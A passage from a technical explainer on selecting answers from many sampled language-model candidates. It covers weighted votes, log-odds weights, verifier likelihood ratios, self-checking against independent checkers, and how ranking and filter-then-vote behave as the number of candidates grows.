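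More candidates make the shares more precise without changing what they estimate. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that a weighted vote can keep failing no matter how many candidates are sampled, even with an exact reward model. For example, if the correct answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight 0.5, the wrong answer wins when the generator produces it more than twice as often as the correct one.

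### How weighted votes compare in experiments

Montgomery and colleagues applied several selection rules to the same 32 candidates per problem, which came from a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their verifier was the small classifier described in the first section. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
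| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The weighted vote beat both of the rules it combines on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the plain vote is small, less than one problem out of 30 on each AIME set. Its lead over choosing the highest score is larger on the three mathematics benchmarks. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports an even larger lead over choosing the highest score, more than 10 points with 128 candidates, averaged across tasks.

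Pessimistic verification, the last rule in the table, uses an answer's average score instead of its total and subtracts a penalty for having few votes. It returns the answer with the highest value of

$$\bar s_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1},$$

where $\bar s_a$ is the average score of the $n_a$ candidates with answer $a$. Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and Montgomery and colleagues used 0.5. For the two invented sets, that value narrowly favours C in set one (0.450 against 0.440 for A) and A in set two (0.380 against 0.367 for B). Raising $\alpha$ to 0.55 reverses both choices, so this rule faces the same trade-off between agreement and high scores.

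Results with generative verifiers are similar. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues found that GenRM needed 6.4 times fewer solutions than a classifier to reach the same accuracy when ranking, but only 2.5 times fewer when the scores were used in a weighted vote. The advantage probably shrank because voting already corrects some of a weaker verifier's mistakes. On GSM8K with 16 solutions, the weighted vote raised GenRM's accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.5%, as there was little room for improvement.

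Taubenfeld and colleagues come closest to comparing verdicts with probabilities as vote weights. They asked nine open-weight models to rate their own solutions 0 or 1, without a rationale, and weighted each vote by either the rating or the probability of the token "1". On average over four datasets, a plain vote needed 18.6 candidates to match the accuracy of ten weighted by probability, and 11.1 to match ten weighted by rating. The accuracy gains relative to a plain vote with ten candidates were small, 1.1% with probabilities and 0.2% with ratings.

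In this experiment, a rating of 0 only reduced a candidate's weight, whereas filter-then-vote would have removed the candidate. A rationale tends to push the probability of "correct" towards 0 or 1, so the gap between the two kinds of weight would probably be smaller for a verifier that reasons first and gives a single verdict.

Weighting votes by the raw probabilities reduced the number of candidates needed by 32%, and rescaling the probabilities with a tuned temperature increased the reduction to 46%. Most of the raw probabilities were close together, so without rescaling the vote was almost unweighted. The ratings that the models stated as 0 or 1 were the best calibrated of the study's four scores but the least useful as weights.

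### Log-odds weights

Set two shows that raw scores can give weak evidence too much weight. A score of 0.60 is little better than a coin flip, but it counts for two thirds as much as a score of 0.90. Log-odds weights correct this by using

$$w(s)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Scores of 0.5, 0.60 and 0.90 have weights of 0, 0.41 and 2.20. In set two, A's total is 2.20 and B's is 1.21, so A wins. A score below 0.5 has a negative weight, so a candidate the verifier rejects lowers its own answer's total.

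These weights come from a standard way of combining evidence, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives for several models that vote between two options, where $s$ is each model's accuracy. If the models' errors are independent, the odds in favour of an option are the product of the odds from each vote, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. B's four scores correspond to odds of 1.5, 1.5, 1.22 and 1.22, which multiply to about 3.4, compared with 9 for A's single score. If all the voters are equally reliable, the weights are equal and the rule becomes a plain majority vote, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also shows.

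Independence is a strong assumption for candidates from one generator and scores from one verifier. If four candidates contain the same misreading of the problem and the verifier fails to detect it, their scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Log-odds weights are also not always an improvement. In set one they give A 2.64, B −2.44 and C 3.48, so C wins, as it does with ranking.

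Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, extend the derivation to any number of answers. They assume that, given the true answer, the candidates are independent of each other and each score depends only on its own candidate. The generator is right with probability $q$, and its errors spread evenly over the other $m-1$ answers. The best weight is then

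$$w_i=\log\frac{P(s_i\mid\text{correct})}{P(s_i\mid\text{wrong})}+\log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}.$$

The first term measures how much more often a correct candidate receives this score than a wrong one. If the scores are calibrated for the problem at hand, so that a share $q$ of candidates is correct, the formula simplifies to

$$w_i=\log\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}+\log(m-1).$$

The second term is zero when there are two possible answers, so only the log-odds remain. With more answers, it adds weight to every vote, because wrong candidates spread over many answers would rarely agree by chance.

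The bonus reverses the outcome in both sets. Set one has three distinct answers, so each candidate gains 0.69, and A beats C by 4.72 to 4.17. Set two has five, so each gains 1.39, and B beats A by 6.76 to 3.58. The formula fails in set two because it assumes that errors spread evenly, but four of the seven wrong candidates share one answer. Whether to trust a single high score or a large group therefore depends on why the group agrees, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

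Kuang and colleagues also estimated the best weights from labelled candidates. These differed greatly between generator-verifier pairs, but low scores consistently had negative weights. For practical use they recommend log-odds with an adjustable zero point, $w(s)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}$, and choose $b$ on a set of labelled problems. The next table gives accuracy on MATH with 32 candidates, averaged over five generators. The verifiers are process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

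| Verifier | Plain vote | Highest score | Basic weighted vote | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.5 |

Ranking did better than the basic weighted vote with one of these verifiers and worse with the other three. The fitted weights beat both methods with all four. Most of the fitted weights' improvement over the basic weighted vote came from two DeepSeek generators. With Qwen-PRM-7B, for instance, those two gained 5.2 and 6.1 points, while the other three generators gained at most 0.6.

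Estimating every term of the full formula worked less well, reaching 60.2% with Qwen-PRM-7B. The formula needs the generator's accuracy on each problem, and for most verifiers the estimates of this accuracy were off by more than 0.2 on average.

Log-odds weights also have no upper limit. A score of 0.999 has a weight of 6.9, and a score that the software rounds to 1 has an infinite weight and decides the vote alone. *Score × Decoder* (2026) describes the same problem with scores based on the generator's own likelihoods. Their range was so wide that one candidate could dominate, which turned the vote into best-of-N. Weights from the model's verification of its own answers were the most reliable. A simple precaution is to cap the scores before taking the logarithm. A cap of 0.90 would return A in both invented sets, although a cap that low also discards real differences between good candidates.

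### Adding a constant, and declining to answer

Mirror-Verifier is the model behind the weighted vote in *Critique to Verify*, which adds a constant to each candidate's verdict fraction. It writes 16 critiques of each candidate, and the constant $\beta$ is 0.15. With $s_i$ for the verdict fraction, the total for an answer with $n_a$ candidates is

$$\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}(s_i+\beta)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}s_i+\beta\,n_a.$$

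The constant adds a small plain vote to the weighted one. It provides a fallback when the verifier rejects every candidate, breaks ties in favour of the more common answer, and limits the verifier's influence. Weights range from 0.15 to 1.15, so eight rejected candidates with the same answer outweigh one that passed all 16 checks. In set one, A still beats B by 2.55 to 2.05 with $\beta=0.15$. B wins once $\beta$ exceeds 0.65, as it does in a plain vote.

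An example from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* shows when such protection matters. The question was whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". Two of three samples correctly answered yes, with scores of 0.001 and 0.074, and one answered no, with 0.416. The verifier had been trained to check mathematics and seems to have scored the answers by connection in meaning instead of alphabetical order. As a result, the weighted vote chose the wrong answer, although the plain vote was right. Adding a constant of 0.15 to each score would not have corrected this, because the constant had to be at least 0.35. Filtering at 0.5 would have rejected all three samples and fallen back on the majority answer, which was right.

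The same verifier still helped on average. With 25 candidates from a small Qwen mathematics model, a weighted vote raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 56.2% to 59.4%. With five candidates, the average rose from 53.0% to 54.5%, but accuracy on 100 logic puzzles fell from 54.6% to 51.4%.

*Critique to Verify* reports Mirror-Verifier's results on five mathematics benchmarks combined, with 16 candidates per problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, the weighted vote was 58.2% accurate, compared with 55.7% for a plain vote. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the figures were 63.0% and 61.8%. The gain with the smaller generator depended on the verifier's reinforcement learning. An earlier version, trained only to imitate critiques, scored 55.5%, slightly below the plain vote.

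The system can also use the scores to decide when to abstain. After the vote, it averages the verdict fractions of the candidates that gave the winning answer and abstains if the average is below 0.20. An average works better here than the total, which grows with the number of candidates even if the verifier gives them all low scores.

*Critique to Verify* measures the benefit with an "honesty score" that awards 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged and multiplied by 100. Abstaining improves the expected score whenever the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. With the smaller generator, a plain vote scored 11.4 and Mirror-Verifier scored 32.7. A system that always answers and is right 58.2% of the time would score 16.4, so about 16 of the 21 extra points came from abstaining and 5 from better answers. With the larger generator, abstaining added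 only about 5 points, for a score of 31.3. The plain vote had to answer every question, although it could have been allowed to abstain whenever its winner had few votes.

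## Measuring whether a verifier is good enough to overrule the majority

Any rule that can correct a wrong majority answer can also spoil a right one. Which happens more often depends on the generator, the verifier and the problems, so published results are a poor guide to a new combination. A test on a few hundred labelled problems is a better one:

1. Choose problems that resemble the ones the system will face. Set some aside for choosing prompts, thresholds and weights, and leave them out of the final comparison.
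2. Sample N candidates per problem, save them, and run the verifier on them once. Every rule then works from the same candidates and verifier outputs, so lucky sampling can't favour one rule.
3. Separate the problems where all candidates agree. Sort the rest by whether the correct answer wins the vote, loses it or is absent.
4. On the problems where candidates disagree, measure the verifier's true and false positive rates.
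5. Apply each rule and count its fixes and breaks relative to self-consistency.
6. Test the difference with a method for paired data.
7. Compare the result with two simpler systems: self-consistency with as many extra samples as the verifier's computation would buy, and the verifier model answering the problems itself.

### Counting fixes and breaks

With $F$ fixes and $B$ breaks on $N$ problems, accuracy changes by $(F-B)/N$. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, also count $O$, the number of problems where the rule changes the majority answer at all:

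$$\Delta A = \frac{O}{N}\left(\frac{F}{O}-\frac{B}{O}\right).$$

A change from one wrong answer to another adds to $O$ but leaves accuracy unchanged.

Two rules with similar net gains can differ in how often they replace a right answer with a wrong one. In one experiment, a model wrote eight Python programs for each competition problem, and the programs' answer replaced the majority answer if enough of them agreed on it. Requiring five programs to agree raised accuracy by 2.15 points, and requiring six raised it by 2.59. But the five-program rule replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 0.67 of every 100 cases, while the six-program rule never did.

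The groups in step 3 limit both counts. A selection rule can fix only the problems where the correct answer is present but loses the vote, and can break only those where it wins a contested vote. Ma and Zhang sampled 16 responses per problem from each of three reasoning models. When the vote was wrong, the responses included the correct answer only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector would have fixed fewer than half of the errors.

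The exact McNemar test in step 6 uses only the problems that one rule gets right and the other gets wrong. If the rules are equally good, each of these problems is as likely to be a fix as a break. Seven fixes and no breaks then have a two-sided probability of $2\times(1/2)^7$, or 0.016. Five fixes and no breaks give 0.063, so a rule needs at least six fixes to reach the usual 0.05 level. On a single 30-problem AIME set, the smallest gain that can pass is therefore 20 points. A larger net gain can still fail if there are breaks. For example, twenty fixes and ten breaks give about 0.10.

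The test assumes that the problems are independent, which is false when the data include two versions of one problem or three generators' attempts at the same problem. A bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly resampling whole source problems, with all their versions and attempts, and recomputing the gain each time.

### The likelihood-ratio criterion

The vote is itself evidence about which answer is right, and a verdict has to outweigh it. Agrawal and colleagues give a criterion for when it does. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that an answer with $v$ votes is right, and $\rho(v)=p(v)/(1-p(v))$ the corresponding odds. By Bayes' rule, a positive verdict multiplies an answer's odds by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A challenger with $v_c$ votes then has odds of $\Lambda\rho(v_c)$, which exceed the odds of a majority answer with $v_m$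 votes when

$$\Lambda > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}.$$

With four candidates per problem on their GSM8K development set, answers with one, two and three votes were right 9.7%, 51.1% and 77.8% of the time, which gives odds of 0.107, 1.04 and 3.50. Overturning a 3–1 split therefore takes a ratio of about 32, and choosing a single-vote answer in a 2–1–1 split takes about 9.7. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

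This criterion is stricter than it needs to be. It raises the challenger's odds but leaves the majority's where they were, although two different answers can't both be right and evidence for one counts against the other. If the challenger is right, it passes at the true positive rate. If the majority is right, the challenger is wrong and passes at the false positive rate. After a positive verdict, the challenger is therefore the more probable answer when

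$$\Lambda > \frac{p(v_m)}{p(v_c)},$$

which is 8.0 for a 3–1 split and 5.3 for a 2–1–1 split. At a ratio of 32, the challenger is already about four times as likely to be right as the majority answer. The lower figure is the break-even point, and the higher one is a sensible bar if breaks cost much more than fixes are worth.

A negative verdict on the majority answer adds evidence against that answer. If the two verdicts are independent, the negative verdict multiplies the ratio by $(1-f)/(1-t)$, where $t$ and $f$ are the true and false positive rates. If both answers pass, the verdicts cancel out and the choice should follow the vote.

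Both thresholds are well above the pass-rate condition for filtering, under which a ratio of just over 3 can reverse a 3–1 split. That condition describes when a correct minority answer will win, but doesn't account for most answers with one vote out of four being wrong.

### Self-checking and an independent checker

Agrawal and colleagues tested the criterion with explicit strategy verification (ESV), a form of filter-then-vote. Three small solvers (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B) wrote four candidates per problem, with only the last two used on the harder benchmarks. If the final answers differed, a checker received one solution for each distinct answer, all in a single prompt and without the vote counts. For each solution it had to:

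- name the strategy;
- quote the facts in the problem that the strategy depends on, and mark whether the solution used each one correctly;
- check the conditions that the method requires;
- give a verdict of "sound" or "flawed".

A program kept only the solutions with a "sound" verdict and no marked errors, then took the usual vote among them. If no solution passed, it used the plain majority of all the solutions.

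About half of the test problems were altered versions of the others. A model made these by changing one condition in each original, and in half of the altered problems, the strategy that worked for the original gave a wrong answer. Each pairing of a problem with a solver counted as one case, for a total of 2,918.

The experiment ran ESV twice on the same candidates with the same prompt. In one run, each solver checked its own work, and in the other, gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model, checked all the candidates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with fixes and breaks in brackets. JEEBench consists of questions from the Indian engineering entrance examination.

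| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| ESV, solver checks itself | 85.1 (18/57) | 54.1 (28/50) | 21.8 (33/50) |
| ESV, gpt-oss-120b checks | 93.5 (61/2) | 62.3 (59/1) | 27.5 (28/1) |
| Free-form judging, gpt-oss-120b | 94.1 (67/1) | 66.0 (99/5) | 36.7 (98/0) |
| Oracle | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

Self-checking lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, although the last loss was not statistically significant. The stronger checker raised it by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. The rates per candidate explain most of the difference:

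| Checker and benchmark | Correct candidates passed (%) | Wrong candidates passed (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver itself, GSM8K | 57.0 | 36.5 | 1.6 |
| Solver itself, MATH-500 | 56.3 | 43.3 | 1.3 |
| Solver itself, JEEBench | 44.6 | 42.5 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GSM8K | 86.7 | 1.8 | 47.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 | 60.8 | 5.2 | 11.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, JEEBench | 25.0 | 0.5 | 48.9 |

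On GSM8K, the self-checker's ratio is at most 2.3 when it judges the challenger "sound" and the majority answer "flawed". That is too low to overturn any untied vote, even by the less strict criterion. The self-checkers often found the relevant evidence but misread it. In one altered problem, Sara was paid only for mowings after the first four. The solver, acting as checker, quoted that condition word for word and then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing.

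The stronger checker passed only nine of 493 wrong candidates, so its ratio of 47.5 is uncertain. A 95% interval for the false positive rate gives a ratio between about 25 and 100. The ratio is clearly above 8, the break-even point for a 3–1 split, but not clearly above 32.

Most of the changed answers didn't depend on that distinction, because 52 of the 66 on GSM8K came from votes more divided than 3–1, including ties. The other 14 overturned 3–1 majorities, with 10 fixes and 2 breaks. On MATH-500, Agrawal and colleagues re-estimated the bar for a 3–1 split at 27.9, more than twice the checker's ratio of 11.8, yet the checker overturned five 3–1 majorities and all five changes were fixes. These counts are small, but they fit the lower bar better.

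JEEBench had the highest likelihood ratio and the smallest gain. The checker passed only a quarter of the correct candidates, and it passed no candidates in 109 of the 138 cases that a selector could have fixed. A test should report both the likelihood ratio, which indicates how far to trust a positive verdict, and the true positive rate, which limits how often there is one to act on.

### Free-form judging did better than the checklist

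The free-form judge in the table was a control for ESV's format. The same checker received the same solutions, again without vote counts, but reasoned without a prescribed format and then named the solution it judged correct or answered "none". The free-form judge was more accurate than ESV by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points. The first difference comes from only seven cases, but the other two are reliable.

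Loosening ESV's acceptance rule would not have closed the gap. "Sound" verdicts almost never came with a marked error, so accepting on the verdict alone gave the same accuracy. The checker became less likely to write "sound" as problems got harder, and Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why. Perhaps certifying every condition of a solution is harder than seeing which of several rival solutions is right. The free-form judge also made no choice in 68.4% of the contested JEEBench cases, but a correct candidate existed in only 6.1% of those.

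The altered problems could have made both methods look better than they are, because gpt-oss-120b was one of the two models that vetted those problems and had already solved every one. On the unaltered originals, which had no such filter, ESV still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points, and free-form judging gained 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2.

The study also tried Universal Self-Consistency, in which the solver reads its own four samples and picks the most consistent one. The changes were +0.9, +0.4 and −1.9 points, none of them significant. So the benefit came from using a stronger model as the checker, and the elaborate format reduced that benefit.

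### Skipping unanimous problems, and two missing baselines

If all candidates agree, no verdict can change the answer, so ESV doesn't call the checker. It skipped the call in 74.1% of GSM8K cases, 38.4% of MATH-500 cases and 10.1% of JEEBench cases. On GSM8K, a checking call used 4,008 tokens, while all four candidates together used 2,379. Skipping unanimous cases cut the average token overhead there from 168% to 43.6%. The overhead was 82.9% on MATH-500 and 100.3% on JEEBench, which are harder. Free-form judging added 20.7% on GSM8K, 48.7% on MATH-500 and 68.5% on JEEBench.

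Skipping the verifier when all candidates agree doesn't reduce accuracy if the system must return one of them. If the system may decline to answer, skipping the verifier removes a chance to reject wrong answers, and 46.2% of the unanimous answers on JEEBench were wrong.

With overheads this large, the natural comparison is a plain vote over more candidates. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gives self-consistency eight samples because its verifier writes about as much text as eight attempts. Agrawal and colleagues didn't run a vote over eight, but they argue that it would have gained little because going from three samples to four added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on the three benchmarks.

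The uneven gains from extra votes weaken that argument. On GSM8K, adding a second sample lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, since a second vote can only match the first or tie with it, and adding a third raised it by 3.2 points. Going from two samples to four added 3.8, 4.6 and 3.0 points. Doubling again to eight would probably add less, but it could still account for a good part of the 3.5 points ESV gained on JEEBench, where its checking used as many tokens as four more candidates.

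The other missing baseline is gpt-oss-120b answering the problems by itself. Ma and Zhang ran a similar control, although their stronger model solved each problem afresh instead of checking solutions. A majority vote over 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right 69.6% of the time. Qwen3-30B then answered each problem eight times, and if at least five of its answers agreed, that answer replaced the vote's. This raised accuracy by 14.0 points, but a vote over Qwen3-30B's eight answers alone was 0.4 points more accurate, so the weaker model's responses had added nothing. ESV's checker has about 117 billion parameters and its solvers have 4 to 12 billion, so the solvers' responses could be adding nothing there too.

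### Verifiers from the same family and from other families

gpt-oss-120b differs from the solvers in family, size and reasoning training, so the ESV experiment can't show which of these made it a better checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. Each verifier judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

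The main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all the solver's solutions that are correct. It predicts how much accuracy improves if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt. In an experiment with 144 solver–verifier pairs, the prediction correlated more strongly with the measured improvement as the maximum number of attempts rose from three to ten.

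Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked solutions from other models in the same family, and largest across families. Stronger models did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. Lu and colleagues also compared numerical representations of two models' solutions and found that the more similar the solutions were, the more wrong ones the verifier accepted. Reasoning training increased false positives in self-verification but improved verification of other families' solutions.

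One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves few errors that the same model could catch in a second check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Part of the pattern follows from the measure. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, so a strong model has less room to raise accuracy when it checks its own answers than when it checks a weaker model's. The false positive rates aren't capped this way, although a strong model's remaining mistakes may be hard for any verifier to detect.

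Gains were also larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

A positive verifier gain doesn't mean that a verifier can improve on a vote. If the solver is right with probability $p$, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f},$$

which exceeds $p$ whenever $t>f$. Any likelihood ratio above 1 therefore gives a positive gain. In the ESV experiment on GSM8K, 34.2% of the distinct candidates in contested cases were correct, and 44.8% of those that the self-checker passed were correct. The checker was informative, with a gain of 10.6 points by this measure, and using it to overrule the vote still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

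### Measuring the rates on contested problems

Step 4 leaves out the unanimous problems because a verifier's overall accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy where the vote is close. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (Shu, 2026) tests replacing one of seven votes from the same model with a vote from another model, which can change the result only on problems decided by a single vote. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the samples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about 86% accurate both overall and on these close problems, and it raised accuracy on them by 24.2 points. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o-mini lowered accuracy on the close problems by 11.2 points. In a smaller programming test, GPT-4.1-mini was right 87.0% of the time overall but only 35.7% of the time where the vote was close. The lower figure comes from 14 close votes on nine problems.

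Shu counted each vote only as right or wrong, as if all wrong votes supported the same answer. In a real vote over answers, the reversed pair's loss shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. The experiment therefore exaggerates the harm a weak verifier would do in practice, but the fall from 87.0% to 35.7% is still a good reason not to rely on overall accuracy.

Pooling candidates from different problems can also inflate the likelihood ratio. Suppose a verifier can't tell correct candidates from wrong ones for the same problem, but passes 90% of all candidates on easy problems and 10% on hard ones. Half the candidates are for easy problems, where 90% are correct, and half are for hard problems, where 10% are correct. Over the whole set, the verifier passes 82% of correct candidates and 18% of wrong ones, a ratio of 4.6. Within each problem the ratio is 1, so the verifier doesn't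 help select a correct candidate.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found a milder version of this on SWE-bench Verified. The verifier scored a random correct candidate higher than a random wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, and 75% of the time when they came from the same task. Comparing correct and wrong candidates only within the same problem, then averaging over problems, avoids the inflation.

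### Correct majorities and correct minorities

Two very different rules can look alike when compared by a single accuracy figure. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a small model to reconstruct a solver's reasoning from the problem and the answer. As a verifier, the model scores a candidate by the average log probability it gives the candidate's reasoning. Korman ranked 32 candidates per problem by this score and kept only problems that had both correct and wrong candidates. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

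| Problems | Number | Plain vote | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, minority of candidates correct | 1,387 | 38.8 | 92.9 |
| Countdown, majority correct | 2,096 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| GSM8K, minority correct | 141 | 19.3 | 38.3 |
| GSM8K, majority correct | 331 | 99.7 | 92.7 |

On GSM8K overall, ranking scored 76.5% and voting 75.4%. The scores are close because ranking's gains and losses nearly cancelled. Ranking got about 27 more problems right where correct candidates were in the minority, and about 23 fewer where they were in the majority. When most candidates are correct, voting is almost perfect, so a verifier that overrules it can do little except add errors.

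Korman's groups depend on whether more than half of the candidates are correct. A correct answer can win with fewer votes than that, so voting still got 19.3% of the third group right. Grouping problems by whether the vote was right, as in step 3, is cleaner, because a rule's breaks are then its errors where the vote was right, and its fixes are its successes where the vote was wrong.

A verifier can do well both when the majority is wrong and when it is right, and still lower accuracy if correct majorities are common enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had models plan disaster-response workflows from a set of 26 tools and took a vote by counting identical plans. GPT-4o then chose among the three most popular plans, given the tools' specifications but not the vote counts. In 181 cases the vote was wrong and a correct plan was among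 those three. GPT-4o found it in 90 of them, or 49.7%, compared with 36.5% expected from random choice. It kept the correct plan in 73% of the 638 contested cases where the vote was right, but switched to a wrong one in the other 175, nearly twice the number of errors it corrected.

Letting the verifier overrule only narrow majorities can prevent many breaks, since 98 of them came from votes where the winner led by at least half of all votes. Chen and colleagues tried a range of limits on the lead. The best limit, 15% of the votes, produced 31 fixes and 27 breaks, but they chose it by looking at the test results. When they chose the limit on some runs and applied it to another, it produced 38 fixes and 39 breaks.

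## How each method errs as the number of candidates grows

A larger batch is more likely to contain a correct candidate, but it can also make a selection rule more likely to choose a wrong one. Filter-then-vote and probability ranking have this problem on different questions. Results with 8 or 32 candidates therefore don't show how a rule will do with 200.

### Filter-then-vote and common mistakes

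Suppose the generator gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, and the verifier passes candidates with that answer at a rate of $t_a$. As N grows, the share of all candidates that have this answer and pass the filter approaches $p_a t_a$. Filter-then-vote therefore settles on

$$\arg\max_a\, p_a t_a.$$

For example, suppose 30% of a generator's samples are correct, 40% share one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered over many other answers. A plain vote would return the wrong answer. If the verifier passes 80% of the correct samples and 20% of those with the leading wrong answer, the samples that pass include 24% of the original set with the correct answer and 8% with the leading wrong one, so a vote among them returns the correct answer.

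The result reverses if the verifier passes the leading wrong answer more than 60% of the time. At 70%, that answer's product is 0.28, and filter-then-vote is right about 43% of the time with 10 candidates, 22% with 200 and 4% with 1,000. So the rule fails when a wrong answer is common and the verifier often passes it, and adding candidates makes failure more likely.

### Ranking and rare mistakes

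Ranking looks only at the highest score in the batch, so a very rare mistake can decide the result. Suppose 1.4% of all samples from the same generator are wrong but outscore every correct one. Assume also that the correct samples outscore all the other wrong ones, which is the best case for ranking. The rule is then right if the batch contains at least one correct candidate and none of the 1.4%, which happens with probability

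$$0.986^N - 0.686^N.$$

This peaks at 84.7% with nine candidates and then falls towards zero. The table compares it with filter-then-vote at the original pass rates of 80% and 20%. It counts filter-then-vote as wrong when no candidate with the correct answer or the leading wrong answer passes.

| Candidates | Batch contains a wrong candidate that outscores every correct one | Ranking is right | Filter-then-vote is right |
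|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 85% | 81% |
| 50 | 51% | 49% | 98% |
| 200 | 94% | 6% | over 99.9% |

The comparison assumes that many of the wrong candidates that pass the filter rank below every correct one, which favors ranking. The high-scoring wrong candidates also pass the filter, but they add at most 1.4% of the samples to any answer's total, while the correct answer has 24%.

Such mistakes are hard to find in advance. A test set of 300 candidates would contain about four of them, and a verifier that judged every other candidate correctly would still be 98.6% accurate.

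### When the correct answer is rare

The advantage reverses if the generator seldom produces the correct answer. Suppose only 2% of samples are correct and the verifier passes all of them, while the leading wrong answer still makes up 40% of samples and passes 20% of the time. Correct samples that pass then make up 2% of the original samples, and passing samples with the wrong answer make up 8%, so filter-then-vote returns the wrong answer for any large N. To return the correct answer, it would need a verifier that passed the wrong answer less than 5% of the time.

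If the correct samples have the highest scores, ranking picks a correct answer whenever the batch contains one, which happens 18% of the time with 10 candidates and 98% with 200. But if one sample in 1,000 were a wrong answer that outscored every correct one, accuracy at 200 candidates would be about 80%, and it would fall further as N grew.

### The general limit for ranking

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, derived what ranking converges to. Take a threshold $x$ and divide the share of correct candidates that score above it by the share of wrong ones that do. Let $c$ be the value this ratio approaches as $x$ rises to the highest possible score. If a single sample is correct with probability $p$, the accuracy of ranking approaches

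$$\frac{c\,p}{1-p+c\,p}.$$

The odds of being right are therefore $c$ times the odds for a single sample. In effect, $c$ is the likelihood ratio of a filter with the strictest possible threshold. In the tail example it is zero, because only wrong candidates have the very highest scores. If many candidates tie at the highest score and ties are broken at random, $c$ is the share of correct candidates that reach that score divided by the share of wrong candidates that do.

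When $c$ is neither zero nor infinite, ranking never becomes fully reliable. Rakhsha and colleagues work through a case where correct solutions have a true score of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the verifier adds random noise from an exponential distribution with mean $\beta$. Here $c = e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a generator that is right 30% of the time, ranking's accuracy levels off at 54% as the number of candidates grows. If the noise were normally distributed, $c$ would be infinite and accuracy would approach 100%. Two verifiers can therefore separate typical correct and wrong candidates about equally well but give very different ranking accuracy at large N.

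The paper also reports real problems of this kind. Qwen2.5-3B answered one multiple-choice mathematics question correctly in 30% of samples, and choosing the candidate with the highest reward-model score gave the right answer less than 80% of the time, even for large N. A limit of 80% would correspond to a $c$ of about 9.3. On roughly 175 of 500 such questions, choosing the best of 64 candidates had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success.

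### Measured accuracy at different N

The clearest recent figures for generative verifiers come from the AgentV-RL experiments of Zhang, Fu and colleagues, who ranked the same pools of candidates by the probability of "True". The table gives accuracy in per cent. Gaokao2023 is a set of problems from the Chinese university entrance examination.

| Verifier | MATH500, N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 | Gaokao2023, N = 32 | N = 128 |
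|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 53.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 46.7 | 48.0 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 35.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, prompted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 14B, prompted | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 52.2 | 51.9 |
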